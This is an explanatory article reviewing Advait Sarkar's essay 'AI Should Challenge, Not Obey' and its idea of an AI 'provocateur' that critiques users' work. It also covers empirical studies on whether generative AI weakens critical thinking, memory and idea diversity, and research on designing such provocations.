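# Advait Sarkar's argument that AI should challenge, not obey

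## The essay and its argument

Advait Sarkar studies human-computer interaction at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) was the October 2024 cover story of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In the essay, Sarkar objected to the way designers treat generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, as assistants that get tasks done. Sarkar proposed a further role, the "provocateur", in which the system criticises a person's work, asks questions about it and offers alternatives, and the person decides how to respond. The subtitle calls for turning "robot secretaries into Socratic gadflies", a reference to Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates likens himself to a gadfly stinging a sluggish horse.

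Sarkar also lectures at the University of Cambridge and University College London, according to *Dr Advait Sarkar*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Much of his earlier research concerned spreadsheets. Although he criticizes AI assistants, his website lists Excel's Copilot among the Microsoft features he helped design, along with Excel's LAMBDA function.

Sarkar submitted the essay on 7 August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and the magazine accepted it on 11 January 2024. It came out online in September 2024, according to another of his essays, *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), and was the cover story of the October issue, according to *Publications & related shenanigans*, the list of works on his website. In November 2024 he posted an extended version on the preprint server arXiv. This version keeps the whole published text and adds passages,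 comments and references in red. The magazine ran the essay as an opinion piece, and it contains no experiment of its own.

### The Jefferson example

The essay opens with a professor of American history who asks Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot answers that "the general consensus" is that Jefferson was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy, tolerance and independence but enslaved hundreds of people and had several children with one of them. The professor teaches a course that disputes the "great white men" account of American history. Students learn that women and people of colour also drove events, and that few of the celebrated men were simply great.

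Sarkar objects that a phrase like "general consensus" leaves out who agrees, on what evidence, and who dissents, though he does not accuse the chatbot of a mistake. Historians learn to ask who constructed an account and why, what sources the author used, what other accounts exist, how they differ and which to believe. The professor knows to ask these questions about the chatbot's paragraph, but a curious reader without that training may not.

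At the end of the essay, Sarkar returns to the question about Jefferson and sketches how a provocateur could have handled it. The system could have added questions to help the reader evaluate its answer. Besides citing sources, it could have helped the reader compare their authority. It could have replaced the prose with an argument map, a diagram that arranges claims, objections and evidence in a hierarchy, to show the case for and against each claim. Or it could have drawn attention to the reader's position and biases on nationalism and slavery. That last idea is the most delicate, since the system would have to know or guess something about the person asking.

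In the extended version, Sarkar adds that the exchange really took place, during a study of data analysis with Bing Chat. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) published that study as *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*. They asked 15 spreadsheet users to bring a problem of their own, and a researcher turned each request into a prompt and typed it in. The paper includes an exchange about Jefferson, but the details differ from the essay's. The user is a doctoral student in history (the list of participants includes no professor), the request is for a biography, and the first reply leaves out Jefferson's ownership of slaves, which the student had expected it to mention. The student then remarks that one could use such a tool to explore "what kind of information is being omitted".

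Perhaps these were two exchanges, or perhaps Sarkar tidied one of them for the essay. Neither possibility weakens the argument much, and the student's version arguably supports it better. A biography can omit slavery and still be true in every sentence, so a fact-checker would pass it. In this case, it took someone with a historian's training to notice the gap.

### Knowledge work, critical thinking and metacognition

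Sarkar thinks that the professor's situation is becoming common across knowledge work. The management writer Peter Drucker popularised that term for work that relies on the mind and systematic education rather than manual labour. Its products include text, analysis, code, designs and decisions. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work* (Sarkar, 2023), a position paper that the essay draws on, argued that once a model can easily produce a text or an image, human effort moves to "critical integration". This means deciding when to use AI, framing the task for it, judging the output and fitting it into the rest of the work. Someone who takes one paragraph from a chatbot's draft, checks a date in it and rewrites the ending is doing critical integration.

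Judging the output requires critical thinking, a term whose definition scholars dispute. Sarkar uses the taxonomy that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956, which ranks kinds of thinking from the simplest upward. The essay names four of its six levels, leaving out comprehension and application: recall of knowledge, analysis (sorting and connecting ideas), synthesis (making new ideas out of existing ones) and evaluation (judging ideas against criteria). For Jefferson, recall means giving the dates of his presidency, analysis means tying each claim to its evidence, synthesis means producing a new account of him, and evaluation means judging his legacy by a stated standard. The professor's question called for evaluation, whereas a summary of what people generally agree on mostly provides material for recall.

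*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2023), which Sarkar co-wrote, defines metacognition as the ability to monitor and control one's own thoughts. Readers use it when they notice that they have not taken in a page and go back to the top. The paper compares a person using generative AI to a manager with a team. The manager must first decide whether to delegate at all, then know what the goal is, break it into tasks that others can carry out, judge the results with the right amount of confidence, and change plans when the results disappoint. A reader of the Jefferson paragraph needs critical thinking to assess it, and metacognition to realise "I don't know enough about Jefferson to assess this". Sarkar presents the provocateur as a proposal that grew out of this work.

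### The premises

Sarkar does not number the steps of the argument, but they come to this:

1. People who do knowledge work increasingly judge and integrate AI output instead of producing the material themselves.
2. Much of that output does not divide into correct and incorrect, so a check for errors is not enough.
3. Assistants that exist to advance a task in the user's direction do not support that kind of judgement.
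4. Software can prompt people to think critically.

Therefore designers should broaden AI's role from assistant to provocateur.

As evidence for the shift from production to integration, Sarkar refers to "recent studies" and cites his own position paper, which illustrates the shift with three studies, in creative writing, visual art and programming. In the writing study, Singh and colleagues gave writers a stream of suggested text, images and music as they worked, and observed what they called "integrative leaps", in which writers interpreted a suggestion to make it fit the story. Some writers used suggestions almost as they stood and others only indirectly, and they still felt that the finished text was theirs. Studies like this are good evidence that integration is real work and takes skill, but they don't measure how much knowledge work has changed in this way, so they don't establish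 "a fundamental change across knowledge work". Later evidence also suggests a shift. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers and concluded that generative AI moves critical thinking toward verifying information, integrating responses and overseeing the task. Sarkar's argument needs only the weaker claim that people who do use AI spend a good part of their effort judging what it gives them.

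The claim about correctness holds for some kinds of work but not others. Questions about Jefferson's legacy, or about whether a strategy paper makes its case, have no single correct answer. But a spreadsheet formula can be right or wrong, and many of the problems that Drosos and colleagues recorded were plain errors. One participant had previously received code that called a nonexistent function. Another asked for an analysis of "Little Red Riding Hood" and got one of a different story. Users with problems like these need better error-checking.

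Sarkar's published essay includes a passage on techniques for making AI output more accurate, such as automatic test generation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). In a footnote to the extended version, he calls the passage a "non sequitur" that peer review obliged him to include. He thinks such techniques are useful where quality can be measured objectively, but that this is rarely possible in tasks that demand critical thinking. He treats his own research on helping people check AI output, under the name "co-audit", as a companion to the AI provocateur.

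Sarkar offers least support for the claim about assistants. He points to the field's metaphors, particularly the titles of two books about getting computers to do what people want, Allen Cypher's *Watch What I Do* and Henry Lieberman's *Your Wish Is My Command*. Titles are weak evidence of what products do to their users. Participants in the Bing Chat study also got some help with their thinking from an ordinary assistant. One, who was hunting for an apartment, was glad that it had raised aspects of the search they had not had a chance to think about. Another compared it to a rubber duck that talks back, after programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a toy duck to see it more clearly. But a researcher on the call asked them to reflect aloud on each reply, and most users have no such prompting, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot. It might be fairer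 to claim that assistants sometimes help people think, though designers do not aim for this. The essay barely addresses the separate, empirical question of whether using assistants also weakens thinking.

The premise that software can prompt critical thinking has the longest research record, nearly all of it from schools and universities. Sarkar concedes that the results may not carry over to professional work, where needs, motives and constraints differ from a student's. Courses in history, nursing and psychology teach critical thinking formally, and those disciplines have some account of what it consists of. Nobody has such an account for preparing a slide deck or drafting a company announcement, so a designer would have to work out what good thinking looks like in those tasks before building anything to encourage it.

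The four premises lead to the conclusion only if better thinking is worth the time and patience that the criticism takes, which is a value judgement. Sarkar assumes that critical thinking is valuable. He treats the demands on time and patience as a problem for designers to solve, and admits that constant criticism would frustrate people. This seems too quick, because a historian planning a course might welcome an hour of objections that an accountant closing the month's books would not want.

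### Double-loop learning and the correction of errors

The extended version includes two passages, not printed in the magazine, in which Sarkar gives the history of his argument. One concerns Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor who studied how organisations learn. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) says that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and he distinguishes two ways of doing so. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is engaged in single-loop learning, because it corrects each deviation without changing its instructions. If it could ask whether 68 degrees was the right setting, it would be engaged in double-loop learning.

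Argyris's example is a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another. They hoped a new structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they installed both, some errors were gone, but the harder ones had become less visible because the managers now competed through the new system.

Sarkar applies the two loops to work with AI. In the inner loop, a person corrects a specific output, and in the outer loop, they reconsider which parts of the job AI should do. He then argues that this picture is too narrow because it still assumes a workflow of removing errors and moving steadily forward.

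The other passage traces that assumption to 19th-century statistics. Astronomers used the method of least squares to recover the underlying law from measurements distorted by imperfect instruments and human eyes. Given measured points (xᵢ, yᵢ), the method picks the line a + bx that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)². Sarkar sees this procedure as an early assistant that takes the scientist's rough sketch, in the form of faulty data, and completes the picture. The method assumes that a true line exists and treats every departure from it as error, whereas a question about Jefferson's legacy has no single true answer to recover.

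The conclusion does not depend on this history. The magazine version of *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* goes straight from critical integration to the complaint about assistants and reaches the same conclusion in the same words. The history helps explain why designers might think of AI as a machine for completing and correcting, but the origin of a technique does not determine what people can build with it two centuries later.

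Sarkar's criticism of Argyris is also a little unfair. It has some basis, since Argyris defines learning in terms of correcting errors, but the purpose of the second loop is to question the goal itself. Sarkar wants a provocateur to ask, among other things, whether the user's work is worth doing at all, which is like asking whether the thermostat should be set to 68 degrees. Argyris could have supported Sarkar's case, because he thought that organisations tend to suppress this kind of inquiry without realising it, which would be a reason to want software that prompts it.

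### Challenge and obedience

The title is more radical than the essay. "Not obey" suggests a machine that refuses instructions, but Sarkar concludes by asking designers to "broaden the notion of AI as assistant, toward AI as provocateur", which leaves the assistant role in place. In the middle of the essay, however, he writes that a provocateur does not complete the user's report, draft the email or write the code. The two statements are consistent if provocateur is one of several roles a system can play. The Jefferson sketches support that reading, because in most of them the questions or the comparison of sources could accompany an ordinary answer, and only the argument map replaces it.

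Sarkar places the provocateur between two figures that he thinks have captured the public imagination, the compliant servant and the science-fiction AI that develops its own feelings and desires and rises up against its makers. He complains that the science-fiction stories, though entertaining, leave people able to picture an alternative to the servant only as a threat. The provocateur challenges the user's work, pointing out a weak argument or an assumption the user has missed. It has no goals of its own, and the essay never describes it refusing a command or acting on its objections. A user who reads its criticism of a report and then sends the report unchanged has still used it properly.

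## Whether AI assistance weakens thinking, and what it means to protect it

In September 2025, Sarkar gave a talk titled "How to stop AI from killing your critical thinking" at TEDAI Vienna, a TED conference about AI. In his annotated transcript, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), he describes an office worker who lets AI summarise the inbox, draft the report, analyse the data and make the slides. He says that people who work like this come up with fewer distinct ideas as a group, put less effort into critical thinking, remember less, and take on extra metacognitive work, such as planning a task for the AI and judging how far to trust the result. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and hardly any of the studies follow people for longer than two weeks.

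### Fewer distinct ideas

People who use the same AI tools tend to produce more similar work, an effect Sarkar calls mechanised convergence. It can happen even when every individual benefits. Suppose ten colleagues each ask a chatbot to suggest names for a new drink. Each may end up with more names than they would have thought of alone, but if the lists overlap, the team has fewer to choose from. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike because the model gave similar suggestions to different people.

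Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measured the effect in argumentative essays. Some participants wrote alone, some with suggestions from GPT-3, and some with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The researchers boiled each essay down to its key points and averaged its similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

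hom(d | t) = (1 / (|Dₜ| − 1)) · Σ sim(d, d′)

Here Dₜ is the set of essays on topic t, the sum runs over every essay d′ except d itself, and sim scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The InstructGPT essays were statistically significantly more alike, and had the highest median score on seven of the ten topics. GPT-3 had no significant effect, although writers accepted its suggestions as often as InstructGPT's. The convergence may therefore have come from the tuning rather than from AI assistance in general. The samples were small, with about ten essays per topic, and both models are long out of date.

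Later experiments with newer models suggest the same thing. Ghods, Liu and colleagues summarise two of them in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* (2025). Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group, and those who had GPT-4 did more work and earned higher ratings, but their ideas varied less as a set. In Doshi and Hauser's study of eight-sentence stories, readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were more alike. Switching to a different chatbot may not help much. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to many different models, and found that the models' answers were far more alike than the people's.

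Despite their title, Ghods and colleagues call the evidence on people who use AI for creative work "consistent and robust". Their challenge concerns what models can produce. They compared stories by language models with 100 standalone stories and with up to ten human replies to each of 100 story prompts from Reddit. When the models had only the prompt, the human stories were more varied on every measure of style. The difference disappeared when the models also had the opening of a human story, and random material worked about as well as the opening. They conclude that models have a "cold-start problem" and can write varied stories if given varied beginnings.

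This is thin evidence against mechanised convergence, because nobody in the study used AI. The authors also say in a footnote that they wrote the paper "provocatively" for a class project, and that its results are better evidence of flawed measures than of homogenisation. That warning also applies to some of the studies that support mechanised convergence. A common measure turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, but the numbers reflect style as well as content, so two writers who share only a tone can seem to share ideas. Vivan Doshi and Mengyuan Li found that style and content can also move in opposite directions. In a large body of writing from before and after language models arrived, themes converged on AI-related topics while styles grew further apart.

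People who use the same AI in an ordinary way probably produce more similar work, but it is less clear that they have thought less. Lee and colleagues, whose paper Sarkar co-wrote, call diversity of output a flawed proxy for critical thinking, since a person who uses a chatbot's text unchanged may have considered it carefully and judged it good enough.

### Less critical effort

Sarkar bases the claim about critical thinking on the survey in the same paper. Lee and colleagues recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and asked each for three real examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 (59%) of the 936 examples the researchers kept.

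The odds that a participant reported thinking critically were about half as high with each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). They were about 30% higher with each extra point of confidence in the participant's own ability (a coefficient of 0.26).

The researchers also asked how much effort each of Bloom's six kinds of thinking took, compared with doing the task without AI. Participants reported less effort in most cases, from 79% of examples for comprehension down to 55% for evaluation, where about 16% reported more. Greater confidence in AI was associated with less effort on five of the six kinds. Greater self-confidence was associated with more effort on only two, application and evaluation, so Sarkar was a little too general when he said in the talk that effort dropped more for people with less confidence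 in themselves.

Lee and colleagues say they did not establish causation. Perhaps people trust AI most on easy tasks that need little scrutiny, in which case a lack of critical thinking does no harm. Some participants also confused less effort overall with less effort on critical thinking. Job demands may sometimes limit critical thinking too. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little room "to ponder over the result".

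An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people in the United States to play a city councillor. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering to deal with the contamination if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay justifying their decision to accept or reject the offer. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

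Half the participants had ten minutes and half had thirty. Within each half, the researchers randomly gave people a chatbot for the first third of the time, for all of it, for the last third, or not at all. Early access helped people who had ten minutes. Those who had the chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With thirty minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance when there was enough time, but their results describe only a "trend" toward lower essay scores, so the thirty-minute finding is weaker. The clearest contrast is that people who started alone did much better with the additional twenty minutes, while those who started with the chatbot did only modestly better.

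Late access may even have helped. Among people given thirty minutes, those who got the chatbot near the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, and their arguments were less one-sided. The study tested one task in one sitting, and the number of arguments is a rough measure of the quality of thought. Still, the result suggests that the effect of AI on critical thinking depends heavily on when people use it and how much time they have.

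### Poorer memory

Zhi and colleagues also asked people to summarise the documents from memory. Among participants given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less than those who had no chatbot.

The largest study of memory that Sarkar cites is *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2025). Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues worked with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven English schools, and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All of them used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for one passage. For the other, 184 pupils took notes and 160 both took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later they sat an unannounced test. The table gives the estimated gain over using the chatbot alone, and the effect size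 d, which is that gain in standard deviations.

| Measure | Maximum score | Notes alone | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention | 20 | +1.92 (d = 0.44) | +0.57 (d = 0.13) |
| Comprehension | 12 | +0.95 (d = 0.38) | +0.35 (d = 0.14) |
| Free recall | 50 | +1.02 (d = 0.21) | −0.08 (no significant difference) |

Pupils remembered and understood more when they took notes than when they used the chatbot. But no group simply read the passage, so the study can't show whether the chatbot helped, harmed or had no effect on their memory. Pupils were also more used to taking notes, which may explain part of the difference. The study doesn't test Sarkar's remark that people who read an AI summary remember less than people who read the document, because every pupil had the full passage.

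Sarkar also claims that people remember less of what they write when AI writes it for them. He cites *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, among other sources, but warns readers to interpret its memory results with care. In the survey paper earlier that year, he and his co-authors had called the evidence that such tools cause "digital amnesia" largely inconclusive. The two experiments justify the narrower claim that people retain less when they use a chatbot instead of working through the material themselves.

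### Heavier metacognitive demands

Here Sarkar cites the paper on metacognition that he wrote with Tankelevitch and others, which reviews other research but does not estimate the size of the burden. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of it. When the 319 workers explained their answers about effort, 56 mentioned having to verify the AI's information, 48 mentioned steering its responses, and 45 mentioned working out what they needed and putting it into a prompt. More mentioned savings, with 111 saying that AI made information easier to find and 129 saying that it automated creating things like drafts and code. The extra work is real, but for many people the savings probably outweigh it. Extra demands also don't necessarily damage thinking. A new manager, for example, has more planning to do than before and may become a better thinker because of it.

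The evidence is better for a related worry, that people misjudge what AI does for them. In the schools experiment, 42% of the pupils who compared the chatbot with note-taking preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. They also rated the chatbot as more helpful, though they learned less with it. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, even though their scores did. If people cannot feel the difference, surveys that ask them how hard they are thinking are a poor way to detect harm or benefit.

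### Lasting decline

The four harms reflect Sarkar's larger claim that small, everyday tasks keep people's "cognitive musculature" in shape for hard problems. He takes the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that when machines take over routine work and leave the exceptions to people, people lose the practice they need to handle those exceptions.

The claim that AI assistance weakens thinking is Sarkar's most serious, and it has the least direct support. *Tools for Thought* (Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal that Sarkar co-wrote, cites a study in which students with unrestricted access to AI did worse once they lost it, but calls directly comparable findings for knowledge work "scant". *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports a null result from a randomised trial in which 50 undergraduates wrote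 an essay without AI two weeks after a first session. Those who had used a language model in the first session averaged 6.50, and the others 6.23. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 points worse for the AI users to 1.6 points better. Researchers would have to follow professionals for years to find out whether long-term delegation to AI weakens their judgement.

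### What "protecting" cognition means

The workshop that this proposal announced, Tools for Thought, took place in Yokohama on 26 April 2025 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Its organisers wanted to connect research on how AI affects thinking with the design of tools that "protect" and "augment" it. They planned for 30 participants and got 56, and accepted 34 papers and portfolios from more than 70 submissions, according to Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues' synthesis of the day, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025).

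Sarkar helped organise the workshop, so its use of his ideas does not show that the wider field has independently taken them up. His talk came five months later and could not have influenced the workshop. The research community is also small. Mina Lee, another organiser, co-wrote both experiments on memory, and several of Sarkar's Microsoft colleagues worked on the one in schools.

The organisers left the meaning of protection open. One of their questions to participants was "What does it mean to protect and augment human cognition?" In the proposal, they cite Sarkar's essay and list AI "provocateurs" among designs that protect cognition by engaging people in worthwhile thinking and augment it by challenging their assumptions. In the synthesis, they discuss protection and augmentation separately, and present provocation as a way to augment cognition. The part on protection mostly describes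 the harm, partly in Sarkar's terms: work shifts from production to critical integration, and groups drift toward mechanised convergence. It also offers an explanation based on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that reflection starts from doubt and requires people to suspend judgement while they inquire. A polished, agreeable answer from a chatbot may remove the doubt before inquiry begins.

The difference between protecting and augmenting thinking matters when testing a design. A reasonable reading is that a tool protects thinking if its users think about as well as they would without AI, and augments it if they think better. Showing that they think better than users of an ordinary chatbot would prove neither, since both groups might still think less well than people working alone. By this standard, giving people the chatbot late in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues protected their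 reasoning, and perhaps augmented it slightly by making their arguments less one-sided.

The organisers also doubted that all of the supposed harm was real. Other researchers had described people's reliance on AI as metacognitive "laziness", and Tankelevitch and colleagues ask in the synthesis when this is simply "resource reallocation". A programmer who lets AI generate code may put the saved effort into designing the system, or may legitimately go home earlier. They suggest studying whole workflows, because a loss in one task may allow a gain in another.

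This reasonable doubt weakens any argument that infers worse thinking from less effort alone, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. If the people who started with a chatbot in the thirty-minute condition had moved their effort to more valuable parts of the task, their essays should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Their essays were probably a little worse, and they also remembered less of what they had read.

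Sarkar also helped organise a second workshop, in Barcelona in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* project page, the first workshop had mapped the field, and the second was to develop "operational frameworks, principles, and tools". In their proposal, also titled *Tools for Thought*, Zhang, von Felten and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of outcome that researchers could measure. Intermediary outcomes are things people make along the way, such as notes and diagrams. Cognitive outcomes are changes in understanding or skill, and task outcomes are the finished work. For a pupil writing a history essay, these would be the notes, what the pupil still understands three days later, and the essay. An ordinary assistant could improve the essay while leaving the pupil with worse notes and less understanding, and a study that graded only the essay would miss this. Zhang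 and colleagues also recommend interaction logs, eye-tracking, tests of understanding and long-term studies, which depend less on people's opinions of their own thinking.

### Why protect human thought at all

At the end of the talk, Sarkar asks why people should care about protecting their thinking if AI comes to think better than they do. He answers that some ways of thinking may always be unique human strengths, including some that people do not know they have. More importantly, in his view, the ability to think well is essential to human agency, empowerment and flourishing.

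Some evidence supports the first reason. Wenger and Kenett found that people's answers varied more than those of different models, so a group of people may have ideas that a set of models would miss. Tankelevitch and colleagues also report in the workshop synthesis that experts in research and journalism hesitate to hand over high-level analysis and decisions to AI because they suspect it lacks the necessary nuance and context.

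But people already knew that they had these strengths, and AI has advanced a good deal since 2025, when both papers came out. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematics problem open since 1991, so humans are no longer the only ones capable of difficult original reasoning. Nobody can check whether AI lacks strengths that people have not yet noticed in themselves. The first reason works best as an argument for caution, because people should not let an ability weaken before they know what it is worth.

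The second reason would apply even if AI surpassed people at everything. If an AI gave better advice than any friend about whether to change careers, the person who has to live with the decision would still have reason to understand it and make it themselves. Psychology may also support this reason. Markus Langer, a contributor to the 2025 workshop, argued that acquiring and evaluating knowledge helps meet basic human needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and that depending too much on AI could threaten all three.

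The argument from flourishing does not settle which kinds of thinking to protect. Sarkar compares the worry about AI with older worries about writing, books and maps, and asks whether it matters if machines can now think for us. He finds the answer "pretty obvious". Yet plenty of people have let satellite navigation replace their sense of direction and do not miss it. The argument is strong when a historian is deciding what to make of Thomas Jefferson, but much weaker when the historian is writing up the minutes of a department meeting.

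## What an AI provocateur does

### Provocations

Sarkar's essay describes the provocateur's job but does not show what its criticism would look like on a screen. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave this criticism the form of a "provocation", a short text in which a language model criticises something by pointing out its risks, biases or limitations, or by proposing an alternative. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used provocations in a tool for drawing up shortlists. They limited each one to two sentences and put it beside the AI suggestion it criticised. They also worded it as a plain factual warning, because a chatty character might have influenced people in ways unrelated to the criticism.

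In one example, the user wants to fund charity projects that help children, and the AI suggests favouring larger grants. The provocation reads, "Larger grants may not always mean more impact on children," and recommends also considering the project's efficiency and scope. It questions an assumption behind the suggestion, which contains no factual error. The user can change the criterion, give it less weight or leave it alone.

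Here the criticism is aimed at the AI's own suggestion, whereas the essay's provocateur questions the user's work. Sarkar and colleagues allow for both, and for criticism of the user's request. For example, someone who asks for ten reasons to open a second shop might first need to hear a reason not to. The researchers began with AI suggestions because they thought people were most likely to accept those passively.

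The instructions required the model to state the risk of using each criterion and, if there was no risk, to "suggest a case where the opposite of the criteria is better". It therefore objected to every suggestion, including good ones. Because these provocations appear whether or not anything is wrong, users have to judge them by their content, and wording them as warnings is slightly misleading.

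Sarkar thinks a provocation can be useful even when the user rejects it. In the TEDAI talk, Sarkar argued that feedback has worked if people understand their work well enough to reject it with confidence. An irrelevant objection can also help, because explaining why it is irrelevant requires the user to say what does matter. Drosos and colleagues compare this to asking a coworker for comments, since people don't feel obliged to follow all of them.

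This is persuasive for objections that miss the point, but less so for false ones. If an AI wrongly objects that a report left out a survey, the user will waste time on the objection or, worse, believe it. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that models can hallucinate in provocations as they do elsewhere. Rejecting an objection is also weak evidence that the user thought about it, because someone who never read it may also leave the work unchanged.

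Provocations also vary in how easily people can act on them. Some suggest a keyword that the software could add at the click of a button, some require data from elsewhere, and some only make people realise they do not understand a term. Some participants in the study by Drosos and colleagues wanted such a button. It would save effort, but it could also make the provocation one more AI suggestion that people accept without thinking.

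### Precedents from education

Much of this comes from research on teaching. In 1988, Gavriel Salomon reported on software that periodically asked students questions as they read, such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" According to Sarkar, the questions produced a lasting improvement in reading comprehension. Drosos and colleagues applied Salomon's idea of critical questions to AI output and had a language model write criticism to fit the task.

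The essay also draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts. Suppose a drinks company claims it should switch to recycled bottles. Its data might be a survey in which customers say they prefer them. The warrant is the assumption that connects the data to the claim, in this case that customers buy what they say they prefer. Backing is support for the warrant, such as past sales figures, and a qualifier is a word like "probably" that limits the claim. Dividing the argument this way makes it easy to see that the warrant is a weak point. Software based on Toulmin's model has helped students write essays with more argument in them. Argument maps, which the essay suggests for the Jefferson question, have also helped learners.

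Sarkar concludes that such software can be "remarkably simple", though he cautions that results with students may not carry over to professionals. One reason, according to Drosos and colleagues, is that people who choose their own software tolerate little extra learning or mental effort.

Sarkar and colleagues discuss a deeper problem raised by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who argues that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject and so is not a skill people can learn once and apply anywhere. Habits such as looking at both sides of an issue make critical thinking more likely, and provocations could encourage them. But if Willingham is right, a provocation about packaging costs will do little for someone who knows nothing about packaging. That is a reason to write criticism for a particular field, an approach other researchers take up in *Promoting Critical Thinking With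 Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026).

The provocations in the shortlisting tool are mostly statements, which is another departure from the research. Salomon's software asked questions, and so did the most successful version of an AI system that Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested in 2023. People judged the logic of socially divisive statements better when the AI asked them a question than when it explained its own assessment. Drosos and colleagues wanted to avoid giving the software a personality, but it could ask questions without having one.

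### Notations instead of chat

Sarkar looks beyond chat, partly because constant criticism could frustrate people, and prefers interfaces that work more like notations. The idea comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson, who called notation a tool of thought because it compresses complex ideas and takes over some of the mental work. When someone multiplies 47 by 36 on paper, for example, the columns keep track of the tens and units, which Roman numerals would not do. Sarkar's other examples include maps, lists and algebra.

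Sarkar suggests how this could work in office software. A word processor could help writers map their arguments, highlight the main claims and link them to evidence. A spreadsheet could guide users to write down the reasoning, assumptions and limitations behind a formula, so that a forecast of 5% growth would appear next to an explanation of where the 5% came from. Design tools could "incorporate interactive dialogue" to generate alternatives and criticise ideas. This last example sounds a lot like chat, so the preference for notation is evidently not a strict rule.

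Notation might not be less annoying, either, since a margin full of objections could be as tiresome as a talkative chatbot. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a writing tool for a week. Participants set up AI "partners" that offered suggestions as they wrote, choosing the partners' roles and how readily they would step in. Participants valued lightweight visuals and wording that did not tell them what to do. This is encouraging and fits Sarkar's preference, though a week with 16 people cannot settle the question.

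### The research agenda

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar and colleagues expect AI's factual mistakes, which they call "gaps we know how to plug", to become rarer. As AI becomes more reliable, people can safely delegate more to it and have less reason to examine its output. But a summary with no errors can still mislead, as the Jefferson biography did, so on this view better models make provocations more necessary.

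Most of the agenda concerns design choices that nobody yet knows how to make:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Target | AI output, the user's own work, the user's request |
| Content | Limitations, biases, risks, alternatives |
| Form | Text, argument maps, other diagrams, narrated video |
| Timing | Always visible, at certain moments, only on request |
| Place | Beside the content, in a chat log, in a separate area |
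| Personalisation | One fixed design, or settings each user can change |

Earlier research gives conflicting guidance on timing. One tool for investors intervened only when they were about to make an important decision, while a language-learning tool interrupted at random. The design choices also affect one another, and every prototype has to make all of them, so it is hard to test any one separately. The paper proposes building a range of prototypes, starting from reasonable guesses, and comparing them.

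They also ask how developers could check the quality of provocations without running a user study each time, and suggest that another language model might grade them. Most responses in the 2024 prototype took 15 to 60 seconds, long enough to frustrate people, although models have changed a lot since then.

Sarkar sets two standards for an AI provocateur's success. In the short term, people should think more deeply and broadly about the task in front of them. In the long term, they should grow as individuals and professionals, with benefits that outlast any single task. The second standard is much harder to meet, because a tool could meet the first every day for years and still leave its users dependent on its prompts.

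### The prototype in the TEDAI talk

In the talk, Sarkar demonstrated a research prototype from the Tools for Thought team at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. His fictional user, Clara, helps run a company that sells bottled drinks. A new industry report has important findings about what consumers think of sustainable packaging, and her colleagues have asked her to write a proposal on how the company should respond.

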